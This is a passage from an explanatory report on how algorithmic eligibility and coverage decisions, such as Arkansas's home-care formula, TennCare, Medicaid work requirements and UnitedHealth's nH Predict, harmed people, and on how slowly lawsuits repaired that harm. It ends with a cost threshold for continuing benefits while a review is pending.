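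### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for home aides for older and disabled people who might otherwise need a nursing home. Until 2016, nurses decided how many hours each person needed. The state then adopted an algorithm that sorted people into groups based on a nurse's answers to a long questionnaire, and each group got a set number of hours. Some of the several thousand people in the program got more hours, but many lost a large part of theirs. Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy who needed help to get out of bed, went from 56 hours a week to 32.

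The state had reasons for the change, since two nurses might give the same person different hours and a formula is at least consistent. But the letters listed people's new totals and not how the algorithm had reached them, and the nurses who visited couldn't explain it either. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the state to give better explanations to people who had sued.

The lawsuits also uncovered mistakes that an ordinary appeal would probably have missed. The software vendor had used a version of the algorithm that didn't properly account for diabetes, and an error in the handling of cerebral palsy had affected hundreds of people, mostly by lowering their hours. Finding either mistake required comparing the program with its intended design. A woman appealing alone could show that 32 hours were too few for her, but she had no way to know that the number came from an error in the program.

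In a separate state case, a judge temporarily stopped the agency from applying the algorithm to a small group who had sued. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November 2017, citing evidence that people had gone without food, stayed in soiled clothes and become sicker for lack of care. In May 2018, the judge blocked the algorithm for everyone because the agency hadn't properly told the public about it before adopting it. By then it had been in effect for more than two years, and neither restored hours nor money could make up for the days people had already spent without help.

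### Letters and hearings in Tennessee

In 2019, Tennessee's Medicaid program, TennCare, began using an eligibility system built by the consulting firm Deloitte. In August 2024, federal judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled in *A.M.C. v. Smith* that the program had sometimes failed to load the right data, put people in the wrong households and made incorrect decisions. TennCare had also followed a wrong rule, ending people's coverage without checking every category under which they might qualify.

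An individual appeal should work well against wrong data. If a woman's file still lists her former husband in her household, his wages may push her over the income limit, and removing him fixes the error. But if the letter says only that her income is too high, she has no reason to suspect that his wages are in the file. TennCare granted a hearing only to people who raised a "valid factual dispute", which is hard to do without knowing which fact decided the case. If TennCare refused her a hearing, she also lost the coverage she would have kept until it took place.

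The lawsuit covered everyone TennCare had dropped since March 2019, except people who asked to leave, but it didn't establish how many of them should have kept their coverage. Crenshaw held that TennCare had violated Medicaid law, constitutional due process and disability law. He wrote that people entitled to Medicaid should not need "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering" to get it. The ruling came more than four years after the plaintiffs sued, too late to help anyone who had gone without treatment in 2019. For three of those years, the pandemic ban on ending coverage protected people more than the lawsuit could.

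### What ended the errors

| System | Errors began | Stopped or ruled unlawful | What ended them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household renewals in Medicaid | April 2023 | September 2023 | An order from the federal regulator |
| MiDAS | October 2013 | 2015 | The agency's own decision, after a federal lawsuit |
| Arkansas home care | January 2016 | May 2018 | A state court's order |
| Robodebt | 2015 | November 2019 | A government decision, as a test case neared its end |
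| Tennessee Medicaid | March 2019 | August 2024 | A federal court's ruling |

CMS acted much faster than the courts. It could see the same pattern in many states, and it pays a large share of their Medicaid costs, so the states had a strong reason to comply. It also didn't have to wait for an injured person to find a lawyer. But a regulator is only this useful when the error violates the regulator's rules. In Australia, the government itself had chosen the method and had a financial reason to keep it.

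### Medicaid's new work requirement

The next mass check of Americans' eligibility begins in most states on 1 January 2027. A 2025 budget law makes Medicaid coverage conditional on work for many adults who qualify through its expansion to more people on low incomes. CMS's *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026) applies to those aged 19 to 64 in 43 states and Washington, D.C. Each month they must spend 80 hours in work, community service or a work program, study at least half-time, or have an income of $580. Pregnant women, parents of children under 14, people who are disabled or medically frail and several other groups are exempt. *Medicaid's work rule is due January 1* (Salcedo, 2026) reports that the federal government expects the rule to apply to 20 million people and projected in June that enrollment would fall by 2.3 million in the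 first fiscal year.

States must check people when they apply and at every renewal, and these adults will have to renew twice a year instead of once. The check usually starts with data the state already has. Wage records can show that someone earned $580, and medical claims can show that someone is ill. Nebraska, which started eight months early, compiled a list of diagnosis and procedure codes for this purpose. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes the list as nearly 300 pages long.

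If the data don't show that a person meets the requirement or is exempt, the state sends a notice, and the person has 30 calendar days to show it. If they don't, the state can deny their application or end their coverage, though they can reapply at any time. MACPAC's interviews suggest that notices commonly take a week to arrive. If the 30 days run from the date on the letter, that delay leaves people about three weeks to respond.

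Automated checks of this kind are much better at confirming that someone works than at showing that someone doesn't. A cashier's wages appear in a database, but a man who volunteers 20 hours a week at a food bank may leave no record that the state can search. Someone whose cancer was diagnosed last week may not yet have a medical claim with the right code. If a state treats missing data as a failure to comply, the volunteer and the patient could both lose coverage despite satisfying the law.

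One solution is to accept a person's signed statement. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *The New Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Are Here* (2026) reports that 29 of the 43 states planned to do this in some form and five had ruled it out. The center, which opposes the work requirement, argues that CMS is unlawfully restricting this option. Signed statements would spare people paperwork, but some would be false, and supporters of the requirement want proof.

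Other states plan stricter checks than the law requires. According to KFF, Arkansas, Idaho, Indiana and New Hampshire intend to look back over more months, and Indiana and New Hampshire also plan to check every quarter. This will be hardest on people with irregular hours. A waiter who reaches 80 hours in nine months out of ten has a 90% chance of passing a one-month check. If the state requires three months in a row and his bad months fall at random, his chance is about 73%.

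The new renewals could also repeat the household error of 2023. If an adult's renewal reveals new information about the family's income or members, the state must also review other members' eligibility. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Releases Guidance on 6-Month Medicaid Renewals for Expansion Adults* (2026) calls for CMS to remind states at this point that they must still give children 12 months of continuous coverage. A system that ignored this requirement could end a child's coverage because of a parent's renewal.

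### The case for the policy

The government's stated aims for the Medicaid work requirement are economic stability, self-sufficiency and independence. Drew Gonshorowski, Nebraska's Medicaid director, told Tradeoffs in *Meet the Man Launching Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026) that the rule was a chance to "reach out a hand" to members, and asked, "Why wait?" Supporters also argue that public money should go only to people who qualify, and expect the rule to save the federal government $325 billion over ten years.

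CMS shares some of the critics' worries about paperwork. Dan Brillman, who runs its Medicaid office, said in a CMS announcement that people shouldn't have to track down documents if the state has data showing they work or are exempt. If states used that data well, most people who comply would never notice the check. This would also improve on earlier work requirements that relied heavily on people to report their own hours.

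The evidence that Medicaid work requirements get people into work is poor. Arkansas introduced one in 2018, and about 18,000 people lost coverage before a federal judge stopped it in March 2019. Researchers who surveyed residents found no rise in employment. They also estimated that more than 95% of the people the rule applied to were already working enough or should have been exempt. The requirement could therefore change the behavior of only a small minority, but everyone else risked losing coverage if their records were incomplete.

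The Congressional Budget Office expects the Medicaid work requirement to leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034, according to Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026). The projected savings don't show that the requirement removes the right people from Medicaid, because the government saves as much by cutting off an eligible person who missed a letter as by cutting off an ineligible one.

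### Nebraska's first results

Nebraska applied its Medicaid work rule to new applicants from 1 May 2026 and to existing members from 1 July. The rule applies to about 70,000 people. A state spokesperson called the start "very successful" because 93% of existing members had kept their coverage and 86% of affected applicants had met the requirement or been exempt, according to a KFF Health News report that The Gilmer Mirror reprinted as *Nebraska Rushed Medicaid Work Rules* (2026).

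Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) is more pessimistic about the state's early figures, reporting that at least 1,090 people had lost coverage or failed to get it. Among existing members who lost coverage at renewal, 92% lost it because they hadn't supplied requested information. Another 4,434 applicants failed to enroll for "any other reason", a category the state hasn't explained.

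The center treats the 92% as evidence that red tape, rather than a lack of work, is causing the losses, and Galewitz (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*. The figure doesn't quite prove this, because a person who isn't working and has no exemption has nothing to send in, and the state would record that as missing information too. As with unappealed insurance denials, the share of people recorded this way who were eligible could be anywhere from very low to very high. Someone would have to contact a sample of them to find out.

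Paperwork was already a common reason for losing Medicaid in Nebraska. KFF's *A Closer Look at Nebraska* reports that 53% of people disenrolled before the rule took effect hadn't completed the renewal process. The new percentage is much higher, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same people.

The data matching seems to work well for people with wages. Of 2,449 members who kept coverage because of a qualifying activity, 97% met the income threshold, so only about 70 relied on hours of work, study or volunteering. Very likely, more people in the program than that qualify in those other ways. Some of them may also meet the income threshold, but others may be among those who didn't send documents.

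Losses so far are smaller than some forecasts. Before the start, CBS News gave an estimate that about 25,000 Nebraskans could lose coverage. If 7% of the 70,000 lost it at each renewal, about 4,900 would lose it in the first round, and a total of about 9,500 after two rounds, or one year. People whose applications fail would add to that total. Nebraska may also be better prepared than most states because it runs its own eligibility computer system, while most states contract theirs out. In September 2025, it used existing data to renew 88% of the people who kept coverage, but its average over the previous six months was 69%.

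One Nebraskan's experience shows that confusion about the work requirement can interrupt care even if the state never applies it. Eli McCreary, a 64-year-old man with kidney cancer, said that a hospital told him he no longer had Medicaid, and that a call-center worker blamed the work requirement. He canceled a CT scan and lost the month he had spent waiting to see one doctor. The state told KFF Health News that his coverage had never lapsed and that he moved to Medicare at 65, before the requirement could apply to him. If the state is right, he had no denial to appeal. Salcedo adds that the number McCreary remembers calling belonged to an outsourced center for food-stamp accounts.

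### State readiness and the six-month delay

Many states doubted they could be ready by January. In October, five governors told the federal government that they couldn't both meet the deadline and protect their residents (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Governors ask HHS for more time to implement Medicaid work requirements*). On 13 November, CMS offered all states a "hold harmless" period until 30 June 2027. A state that accepts must still check everyone, but it doesn't deny or end coverage solely because someone fails the work requirement.

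This lets a state run its system on real people and find errors before they do damage. CMS urges states to test how their programs handle missing, outdated or conflicting information. A similar trial in Michigan might have exposed MiDAS's averaging problem before anyone lost a tax refund. But the trial works only if states investigate the cases of people their systems would have cut off, rather than just count them.

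States have until 11 December to decide whether to take extra time before starting Medicaid's new work requirements. By late November about a dozen had indicated that they would, according to *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Iowa declined the extra time and planned to start on 1 December. An executive at Conduent, a contractor that helps several states run Medicaid, said many states were prepared but some were vulnerable because their computers were decades old or their plans were out of date.

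The same 2025 law widened the work requirement for SNAP, the food-assistance program, and participation fell 14% nationally between June 2025 and August 2026, faster than forecasters had expected. Some of that decline may be people who no longer qualify, but in Arizona, where participation fell by about half, state officials blamed their own difficulties in applying the new rules.

Nineteen states and Washington, D.C., have asked for more time to implement Medicaid work requirements (Casolo, 2026, *19 states push for 6-month delay in Medicaid work requirement implementation*). The law allows CMS to grant delays until the end of 2028 to states making a good-faith effort, but the agency hadn't granted any by early December.

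States have had mixed results in court. In July a federal judge refused to pause the regulation because he wasn't convinced that it would cause the states irreparable harm (Olsen, 2026, *Judge rejects states’ bid to pause Medicaid work requirements*). Medicaid patients were the people likely to suffer lasting harm, but the states had to show an injury of their own. In October a federal judge in Massachusetts struck down a rule that would have required medically frail people to prove that their condition significantly limited their ability to meet the requirement. Unlike the earlier lawsuits, this one ended the challenged rule before most states had used it to cut anyone off.

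Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, have promised to repeal the requirement, but President Trump could veto a repeal. North Carolina has accepted the grace period for more than 740,000 people, but it will still judge someone who renews in July on what they did from January to June. People who think the delay means the requirement starts in July may learn of their mistake too late to work the missing hours.

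## What lawsuits can repair, and how late

*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, the lawsuit over nH Predict, began in November 2023. Three years later, judges have decided which claims can go ahead and which documents UnitedHealth must hand over, but not whether the company wrongly ended anyone's coverage.

### Gene Lokken's care and the court's calendar

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in a fall in May 2022. According to his family, he spent weeks in a nursing facility before he was well enough for physical therapy, and UnitedHealthcare stopped paying after 19 days of therapy. Their appeals failed. They say they paid about $150,000 for his care over the following year, until he died in July 2023.

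In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that Lokken was in hospital in May 2022, that his records show the two fractures, that he had therapy in early July, that it didn't cover the services he received after the denial, and that someone appealed on his behalf. It denies using nH Predict in the way the lawsuit alleges.

The estates of Lokken and another patient, Dale Tetzloff, filed the *Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2023). An amended complaint in April 2024 added more patients, including Carol Clemens. The plaintiffs want damages and a court order to stop the practice. The table starts from July 2022, when, according to his family, Lokken's coverage ended.

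| Event | Date | Time since coverage ended |
|---|---|---|
| Lokken dies | July 2023 | 1 year |
| The two estates sue | 14 November 2023 | 1 year 4 months |
| A judge lets two of seven claims proceed | 13 February 2025 | 2 years 7 months |
| A judge refuses to split the gathering of evidence | September 2025 | 3 years 2 months |
| A judge orders UnitedHealth to disclose documents | 9 March 2026 | 3 years 8 months |
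| Plaintiffs' deadline to seek class-action status | 31 December 2026 | 4 years 5 months |
| Case due to be ready for trial | 6 December 2027 | 5 years 5 months |

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota set the last two dates in its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May. That order postponed the dates in the court's *Amended Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025), which had set the class-action deadline for 18 September 2026. The court may have postponed them again, because Georgetown Law, which tracks the case, lists another scheduling order dated 18 September 2026. Even if the dates set in May hold, the wait for a trial will have been about a hundred times as long as the therapy UnitedHealth paid for, and either side could appeal the result.

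Lokken's loss is easier to repair than most because his family had money and he kept receiving care. Repayment with interest would cover much of the harm, though it would go to his heirs. Other plaintiffs allege that they went without care and got worse.

### Suing before the appeals are over

Exhaustion is the rule that a person must finish administrative appeals before going to court. It lets an agency correct its own mistakes and gives judges a full record to review. It works badly for someone in a nursing facility, who will usually no longer need the care by the time she is allowed to sue.

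None of the Lokken plaintiffs had finished their appeals. They argued that they didn't have to, because they were challenging how UnitedHealth made its decisions rather than the decisions themselves. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim of the Minnesota court rejected this argument. He reasoned that their complaint was ultimately about denied benefits, so the exhaustion requirement applied.

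Tunheim then excused the plaintiffs from having to exhaust their administrative appeals before suing. The Supreme Court's decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge* gives three grounds for excusing exhaustion: the claim is separate from the claim for benefits, waiting would cause irreparable harm, or further appeals would be futile. Tunheim found that the plaintiffs lacked the first but had the other two, and that this was enough. The federal appeals court above him has never settled whether a plaintiff needs all three. UnitedHealth still denies that Tunheim's court has jurisdiction, so this part of the ruling could matter again on appeal.

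On irreparable harm, Tunheim relied on the fact that insurers approve post-acute care before or during treatment. A patient who loses coverage must pay for the care herself or go without it, and the plaintiffs alleged that some who went without got worse or died. Paying for the care later would not undo that. He contrasted this with an earlier Minnesota case in which benefits continued during the appeal and the court found no irreparable harm. An insurer that kept paying during the appeal would therefore have a much better argument for making patients finish it before suing.

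The plaintiffs argue that appealing is futile because UnitedHealth issues a new denial whenever a patient wins an appeal, and pays the few claims that reach the last stages so that none ever becomes ready for a court. Tunheim had to take both allegations as true, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case this early assumes that the plaintiffs can prove their facts. UnitedHealth denies both.

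Acentra's figures on repeated notices make the first allegation plausible, although they cover many insurers. The second is harder to judge, because an insurer should pay a valid claim, even late in an appeal, if it sees better evidence. The plaintiffs would have a stronger argument if UnitedHealth regularly paid just before a ruling that a patient could have challenged in court. The dates in its appeal files should show whether it did.

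### Why only a contract claim is left

Five of the lawsuit's seven claims failed for a different reason, preemption, which means that federal law displaces state law. Since 2003, federal standards for Medicare Advantage have preempted almost all state law on the same subject, except rules on licensing and solvency. Before that, they preempted only state laws that were inconsistent with them.

One of the five claims was insurance bad faith, which in many states lets a policyholder seek damages when an insurer unreasonably denies coverage. Tunheim would have had to decide whether the denials were reasonable, and Medicare's rules already govern how plans make coverage decisions. The claim that UnitedHealth had unjustly enriched itself concerned what services it owed, which Medicare also regulates. The other three relied on Oregon, Minnesota and California laws about how insurers should handle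 claims.

The two surviving claims depend on UnitedHealth's own documents. The company told members in its policy that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care. Tunheim held that a court could apply ordinary contract law to check whether the company kept this promise, without deciding what Medicare requires. He later confirmed that the plaintiffs could sue only over breaches of the policy's terms.

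This leaves the narrow question of who or what made each decision. If a physician read a patient's whole file, misjudged it and ended her coverage two weeks early, she would have good grounds for an appeal but probably no claim under this promise. If a program alone ended another patient's coverage on the right day, UnitedHealth might have broken the promise without depriving him of any care. The plaintiffs could therefore lose even if they proved that many denials were wrong.

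The policy wording mentions clinical staff as well as physicians, so UnitedHealth could argue that a nurse who relied heavily on nH Predict was still making the decision. The court would then have to decide how much reliance on a forecast is too much, which is close to the question critics of these tools wanted a court to answer. But even a clear answer would bind UnitedHealth only as long as its policies contained similar language.

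### What UnitedHealth must disclose

In August 2025 UnitedHealth asked the court to split discovery, the stage when each side must give the other relevant evidence. The first part would have covered only whether the company used nH Predict in place of its medical directors to end the named plaintiffs' nursing-facility coverage. UnitedHealth would then have asked for judgment in its favor before anyone examined its treatment of other members.

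Granting the request might have ended a weak case quickly, but it would also have kept the plaintiffs from looking for patterns across thousands of patients. One person's file may not show whether a program or a doctor actually made the decision. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused the request at a hearing on 4 September and confirmed her ruling four days later in an *Order* (2025). She considered the questions about the named plaintiffs too closely connected with those about everyone else.

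The two sides soon argued about the scope of discovery again, and Elkins settled most of the dispute in a further *Order* (2026) on 9 March.

| Subject | UnitedHealth must disclose | UnitedHealth need not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and training | Those for skilled nursing facilities since January 2017 | Those for rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals |
| nH Predict | Documents on its design, purpose and use, and who developed it | Its source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
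| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and on expected savings | The companies' overall value, revenue and profit |
| Investigations | Government inquiries into AI in post-acute claims | Internal inquiries into other algorithms |
| Employees | Evaluation, pay and discipline records for post-acute coordinators and medical directors | Discipline records for all other naviHealth staff |
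| Termination notices | Who decided to issue them for 300 members of the proposed class | Who decided for everyone else |

UnitedHealth must also hand over its internal AI Review Board's records on nH Predict and name the board's members.

The coordinators' records, which UnitedHealth had opposed handing over, may be the most useful evidence. If coordinators lost pay or their jobs for recommending longer stays, that would support the claim that the forecast decided cases before a doctor saw them. UnitedHealth's account would be much more credible if managers rarely looked at how far stays departed from the forecast.

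Leaving out the code and data makes sense for a contract claim, since UnitedHealth could break its promise whether or not the program is accurate. But the case may then end without any outsider testing nH Predict's forecasts. The plaintiffs will have to rely on whatever studies UnitedHealth did itself, which it must produce.

Elkins gave UnitedHealth 21 days. Hilton reported in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* that the company asked for another month because of the volume of records, which covered almost a decade. *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) allowed a further short extension in May. Each delay was reasonable for a job of that size, but the delays and the dispute itself took up most of the spring.

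### Premium refunds and plaintiffs who have died

In their *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs propose two ways to calculate damages. The court could compensate members for what they may have overpaid for insurance that came with less human review than the policy promised, or for the breach itself.

Refunding part of the premium suits a class action, because a judge must decide whether the members' claims have enough in common to try together. Everyone who bought the same plan could receive a similar refund, whereas injuries from lost therapy differ between patients. But the refund would depend little on how much a member was harmed. If the missing review made a plan worth $10 a month less, a member of five years would receive $600, whether she had never needed a nursing home or had paid for a year in one. Many Medicare Advantage members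 also pay no premium beyond the standard Medicare one, which could make an overpayment harder to show.

In August 2026, UnitedHealth Group asked in its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) to add another defense against the refund theory. It relies on the filed-rate doctrine, under which people generally can't sue over a price that a company has filed with a federal regulator. Medicare Advantage insurers submit bids to CMS every year. The plaintiffs objected that UnitedHealth had known about the refund theory since 2023 and had waited three months after identifying the defense. Elkins allowed the defense on 1 September, according to a *Minute Entry* (2026), and gave the plaintiffs another month to produce their expert evidence. She hasn't decided whether the defense is correct. If it is, the plaintiffs may have to rely on compensation for individual breaches, which is harder to calculate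 for a whole class.

Two more plaintiffs died while these arguments went on. Their lawyers reported in July, in *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026), that Carol Clemens had died on 3 January 2026, two years after she went home from her nursing facility, and William Hull on 13 February. The motion does not link either death to a denial. UnitedHealth didn't object to their families taking over the claims. Clemens's husband and Hull's wife and daughter now appear in the case on behalf of the estates.

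Frank Perry's estate now represents him too. Of the five patients who sued in their own names in April 2024, only Glennette Kell and Darlene Buckner still do. The claims survive, but an order to review future cases properly can no longer help the others.

### The Humana and Cigna cases

Humana members brought a similar case, *Barrows v. Humana*, in Kentucky in December 2023. In the *Plaintiffs' First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023), five of them allege that Humana used nH Predict in place of doctors. One is JoAnne Barrows, who was 86 when she broke her leg. She says that her doctor told her to put no weight on it for six weeks, and that Humana moved to end her nursing-facility coverage after two weeks.

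In August 2025 the Kentucky court let the case continue in part. It ruled that patients didn't have to exhaust their appeals before suing, because it treated the lawsuit as a challenge to how Humana made its decisions rather than a request for the benefits it had denied. Tunheim had rejected this argument six months earlier. The Kentucky approach is easier on patients, who wouldn't have to show irreparable harm or prove that appeals were useless. But the less a lawsuit concerns the benefits themselves, the weaker its case for repaying them. Different appeals courts also review the two courts' rulings, so members of the two insurers could end up with different rights to sue over the same program. No trial has tested the allegations against Humana.

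The Cigna case, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, began in California in July 2023 and concerns PxDx, the system that matches procedure codes with diagnoses. The patients weren't in Medicare, so they didn't have to exhaust Medicare appeals. As in Minnesota, their best argument relied on the insurer's own wording. They argued that Cigna's plans promised a decision by a medical director, and that signing off on a batch of automated mismatches didn't count as one. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to proceed, including this argument.

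That case is moving at about the same speed. A *Minute Order* (2026) from April gave the patients until 15 October to ask for class-action status and set 24 February 2027 as the deadline for the last written argument on it. A ruling is unlikely before that date, which is more than three and a half years after the case began. The delay does less damage here because the lead plaintiff, Suzanne Kisting-Leung, says Cigna left her with $723 in bills for two ultrasounds she had already had.

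### What employer plans owe for an injury

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) lets most people with insurance through a private employer sue for the benefit their plan owed. It generally doesn't let them recover damages for an injury caused by going without that benefit, and it overrides state laws that would.

*Corcoran v. United HealthCare*, a 1992 appeals court decision, is a stark example. Florence Corcoran's obstetrician wanted her hospitalized for the last part of a high-risk pregnancy. The company that reviewed care for her employer's plan instead approved ten hours a day of home nursing. The baby died while the nurse was off duty. The judges held that ERISA barred the parents' state wrongful-death claim and provided no other remedy. They acknowledged that this left the couple with "no remedy, state or federal, for what may have been a serious mistake".

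The Supreme Court extended this reasoning in *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004). Juan Davila developed internal bleeding after his insurer made him try a cheaper painkiller before the one his doctor prescribed. Ruby Calad returned to the hospital with complications after her insurer refused to extend her stay following surgery. A Texas law let patients sue for such injuries, but the justices unanimously held that it could not be used against plans covered by ERISA. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed with the result but urged Congress and the Court to reconsider the system that produced it.

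Under ERISA, a patient who suffers less harm can win more money. For example, a plan might wrongly end nursing-facility coverage a week early for two 50-year-old women, when a day costs $450. The first pays for the week herself, recovers fully and can sue for $3,150. The second can't pay, so she goes home, where she breaks a hip. She has no nursing-facility bill for the plan to reimburse, and she can't sue the plan for the broken hip.

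Death can have the same effect. In *Rose v. PSA Airlines* (2023), a man died after his plan refused to cover a heart transplant. A federal appeals court held that his mother couldn't claim plan benefits for the cost of an operation he never had. The court left open a claim to money the defendants had saved, if she could trace it to particular funds.

The argument for these limits is that employers don't have to offer health insurance, and Congress wanted to keep the cost predictable for those who did. Large jury awards could also push plans into paying for treatments that don't work. In 1993, in a case ERISA did not cover, a California jury awarded $89 million to the family of Nelene Fox, whose insurer had refused to pay for high-dose chemotherapy with a bone marrow transplant for breast cancer. Randomized trials later found that such patients lived no longer with this treatment than with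 standard chemotherapy.

Still, this is a better argument for capping damages than for excluding them. If the most an insurer can lose is the money it should have paid anyway, plus perhaps the patient's legal fees, a wrongful denial carries little financial risk, especially since many patients will never sue.

### Why urgent court orders are rare

The court in *Davila* suggested that the patients could have paid for the treatment and sued for the money, or asked a judge for a preliminary injunction, an order requiring the insurer to cover it while the case continued. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days or even hours. Of the remedies a court can offer, this order comes closest to solving remedy latency.

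To get an injunction, a patient must normally show that she will probably win the case, that she is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that her hardship outweighs the insurer's, and that the order is in the public interest. The judge may also require her to post security to cover the insurer's costs if she turns out to be wrong.

A nursing-facility patient would often have a good case on harm but almost no time to prove the rest. She would have about two days between the notice and the end of coverage to find a lawyer, get her records, and find a doctor willing to give a sworn statement. In Medicare, she would also have to persuade the judge to let her sue before finishing her appeals, which took the Lokken plaintiffs 15 months.

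If a family can afford to keep paying for the care, the insurer can argue that the only harm is financial and that a later refund would repair it. A family that can't afford the care usually can't afford a lawyer either. Lawyers often work for a share of the damages, but winning back a few weeks of coverage leaves little money to share. ERISA allows a judge to make the plan pay a successful patient's legal fees, but this helps only if a lawyer will take the case at the risk of not being paid.

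Quick rulings also carry risks. In the early 1990s, several judges ordered insurers to cover the same bone marrow transplants that Fox's insurer had refused, often relying on the patient's own doctors. Some of those women went through a punishing treatment that turned out to be no better than the ordinary one. An extra week of nursing care is much safer and far cheaper, so judges have less reason for caution in the cases discussed here.

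### Thirteen years to win an appeal

A class action can do more for future patients than for the people who bring it, and the case over hospital "observation status" gives some idea of how long that takes. Traditional Medicare pays for a nursing-facility stay only after at least three days as a hospital inpatient. Hospitals sometimes admit a patient and then reclassify her as an outpatient under observation. She can spend four nights in the same bed with the same treatment and leave without nursing-facility coverage. Until recently, she had no way to appeal the change.

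Patients sued the government over this in November 2011. A judge dismissed the case in 2013, an appeals court revived it in 2015, and it went to trial in 2019. The patients won in 2020 and again on appeal in January 2022, in *Barrows v. Becerra*. (The Barrows in that case has no connection with the one suing Humana.) CMS then took until October 2024 to publish the rules for the new appeals.

The first appeals opened in January 2025, more than 13 years after the lawsuit began. People whose hospitals had reclassified them as far back as 2009 had until 2 January 2026 to apply. The earliest patients, or their heirs, would have needed records that were 16 years old. These appeals can lead to refunds for people who paid for a nursing facility, but a patient who went home because she couldn't pay has little to recover.

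Current patients have had a much better remedy since February 2025. Hospitals must now tell them about the change and their right to appeal it, and a patient who appeals before leaving can get a decision from a Quality Improvement Organization in about a day.

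## Which way to err when a decision cannot be undone in time

Even during a one-day review, the benefit must either continue or stop. Stopping it will sometimes injure a person who was entitled to it, and continuing it will sometimes waste money on a person who wasn't. The better default depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it does.

### The threshold

Let p be the chance that a denial is wrong. Let H be the harm of wrongly stopping the benefit, counting only harm that nothing later repairs. Let C be the cost of continuing a benefit that should have stopped, counting only what the payer can't recover. Stopping at once has an expected cost of p × H, while continuing until a review decides has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Continuing is therefore better when

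p × H > (1 − p) × C.

Adding p × C to both sides and dividing by C + H gives the threshold:

p > C / (C + H).

Suppose a nursing facility costs $500 a day and a review takes three days, so C is $1,500. The daily rate is a round figure between the $450 used in earlier examples and the $591 that Werner and colleagues estimated for an extra day. Suppose also that H is $20,000, an invented figure that would be right if one wrongful cutoff in 20 caused an injury worth $400,000 and the other 19 did no lasting harm. Continuing is then better if p is above 7%. If the review takes 60 days, C is $30,000 and the threshold rises to 60%.

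The table gives the threshold for other review times and other values of H.

| Length of review | C | Threshold if H is $5,000 | Threshold if H is $20,000 | Threshold if H is $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $500 | 9% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 3 days | $1,500 | 23% | 7% | 1.5% |
| 14 days | $7,000 | 58% | 26% | 7% |
| 60 days | $30,000 | 86% | 60% | 23% |

Reviewers side with the patient in about half of fast appeals against the end of Medicare Advantage post-acute care. If the chance that a denial is wrong (p) is 49% and the harm from wrongly stopping care (H) is $20,000, continuing care is better if the review takes no more than about 38 days. If p is only 13%, the share of denials that federal inspectors once objected to, the limit is about six days. Continued care costs more the longer a review takes, so a slow review can make it too expensive to justify even when many denials are wrong.

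These figures assume that the reviewer is always right, which is a poor assumption given how often Quality Improvement Organizations do not uphold their own first decisions. If reviewers catch only 60% of wrong denials, continuing prevents only 60% of the harm, and the three-day threshold rises from 7% to 11%.

### Injunctions and option value

Judges make the same comparison when someone asks for a preliminary injunction. Law professor John Leubsdorf argued in 1978 that the test for these orders is best understood as an attempt to minimize the expected harm from mistakes. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (1986), a maker of surgical staplers had cut off its distributor, and Richard Posner's appeals court upheld an order keeping the contract in force until trial. Posner turned Leubsdorf's idea into a formula, writing that a judge should grant such an order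 if the plaintiff's chance of winning times her irreparable harm exceeds the defendant's chance of winning times his. This is the inequality above, with a patient as plaintiff and an insurer as defendant.

Posner offered the formula as an aid to thinking, not a new legal standard, and many courts require more. Lynch (2023), in *Preliminary Injunctions in Public Law*, describes how some appeals courts have adopted a more rigid test since the Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. A patient with a 20% chance of being right would keep her therapy for the three days under the formula, but she would fail a test that requires probable success, however badly she might be hurt.

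Bray (2026) explains in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* why only irreparable losses belong in the comparison. A plaintiff usually has to post a bond, and any loss the defendant could recover from it is left out. Requiring patients to repay the insurer if they lose similarly reduces C, but it moves the loss to the patient, who may give up the care to avoid the debt. A bond from the insurer would help even less, because money can't reverse an injury such as a broken hip.

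Bray also stresses that a judge can make a temporary order short and revisit it as the evidence improves. The same applies to benefits. During a 60-day review, an insurer could continue a stay for a week at a cost of $3,500 rather than commit $30,000 on the first day. It could then get a new assessment from the facility and repeat the comparison with a better estimate of p.

Lichtman (2007) argues in *Irreparable Benefits* that the usual formula omits the gains that a wrong order can give someone and that nobody takes back. An insurer that wrongly ends coverage saves three days' payment, or $1,500, and may keep it. Adding that amount to H lowers the threshold only from 7.0% to 6.5%. The gain matters more for incentives, since an insurer that profits from its mistakes has less reason to avoid them.

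Economists have studied a related problem in which waiting provides information. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop a piece of wild land if development is permanent and its benefits are uncertain. Preserving the land for now keeps both choices open. In Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997), the value of keeping the option is

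E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]),

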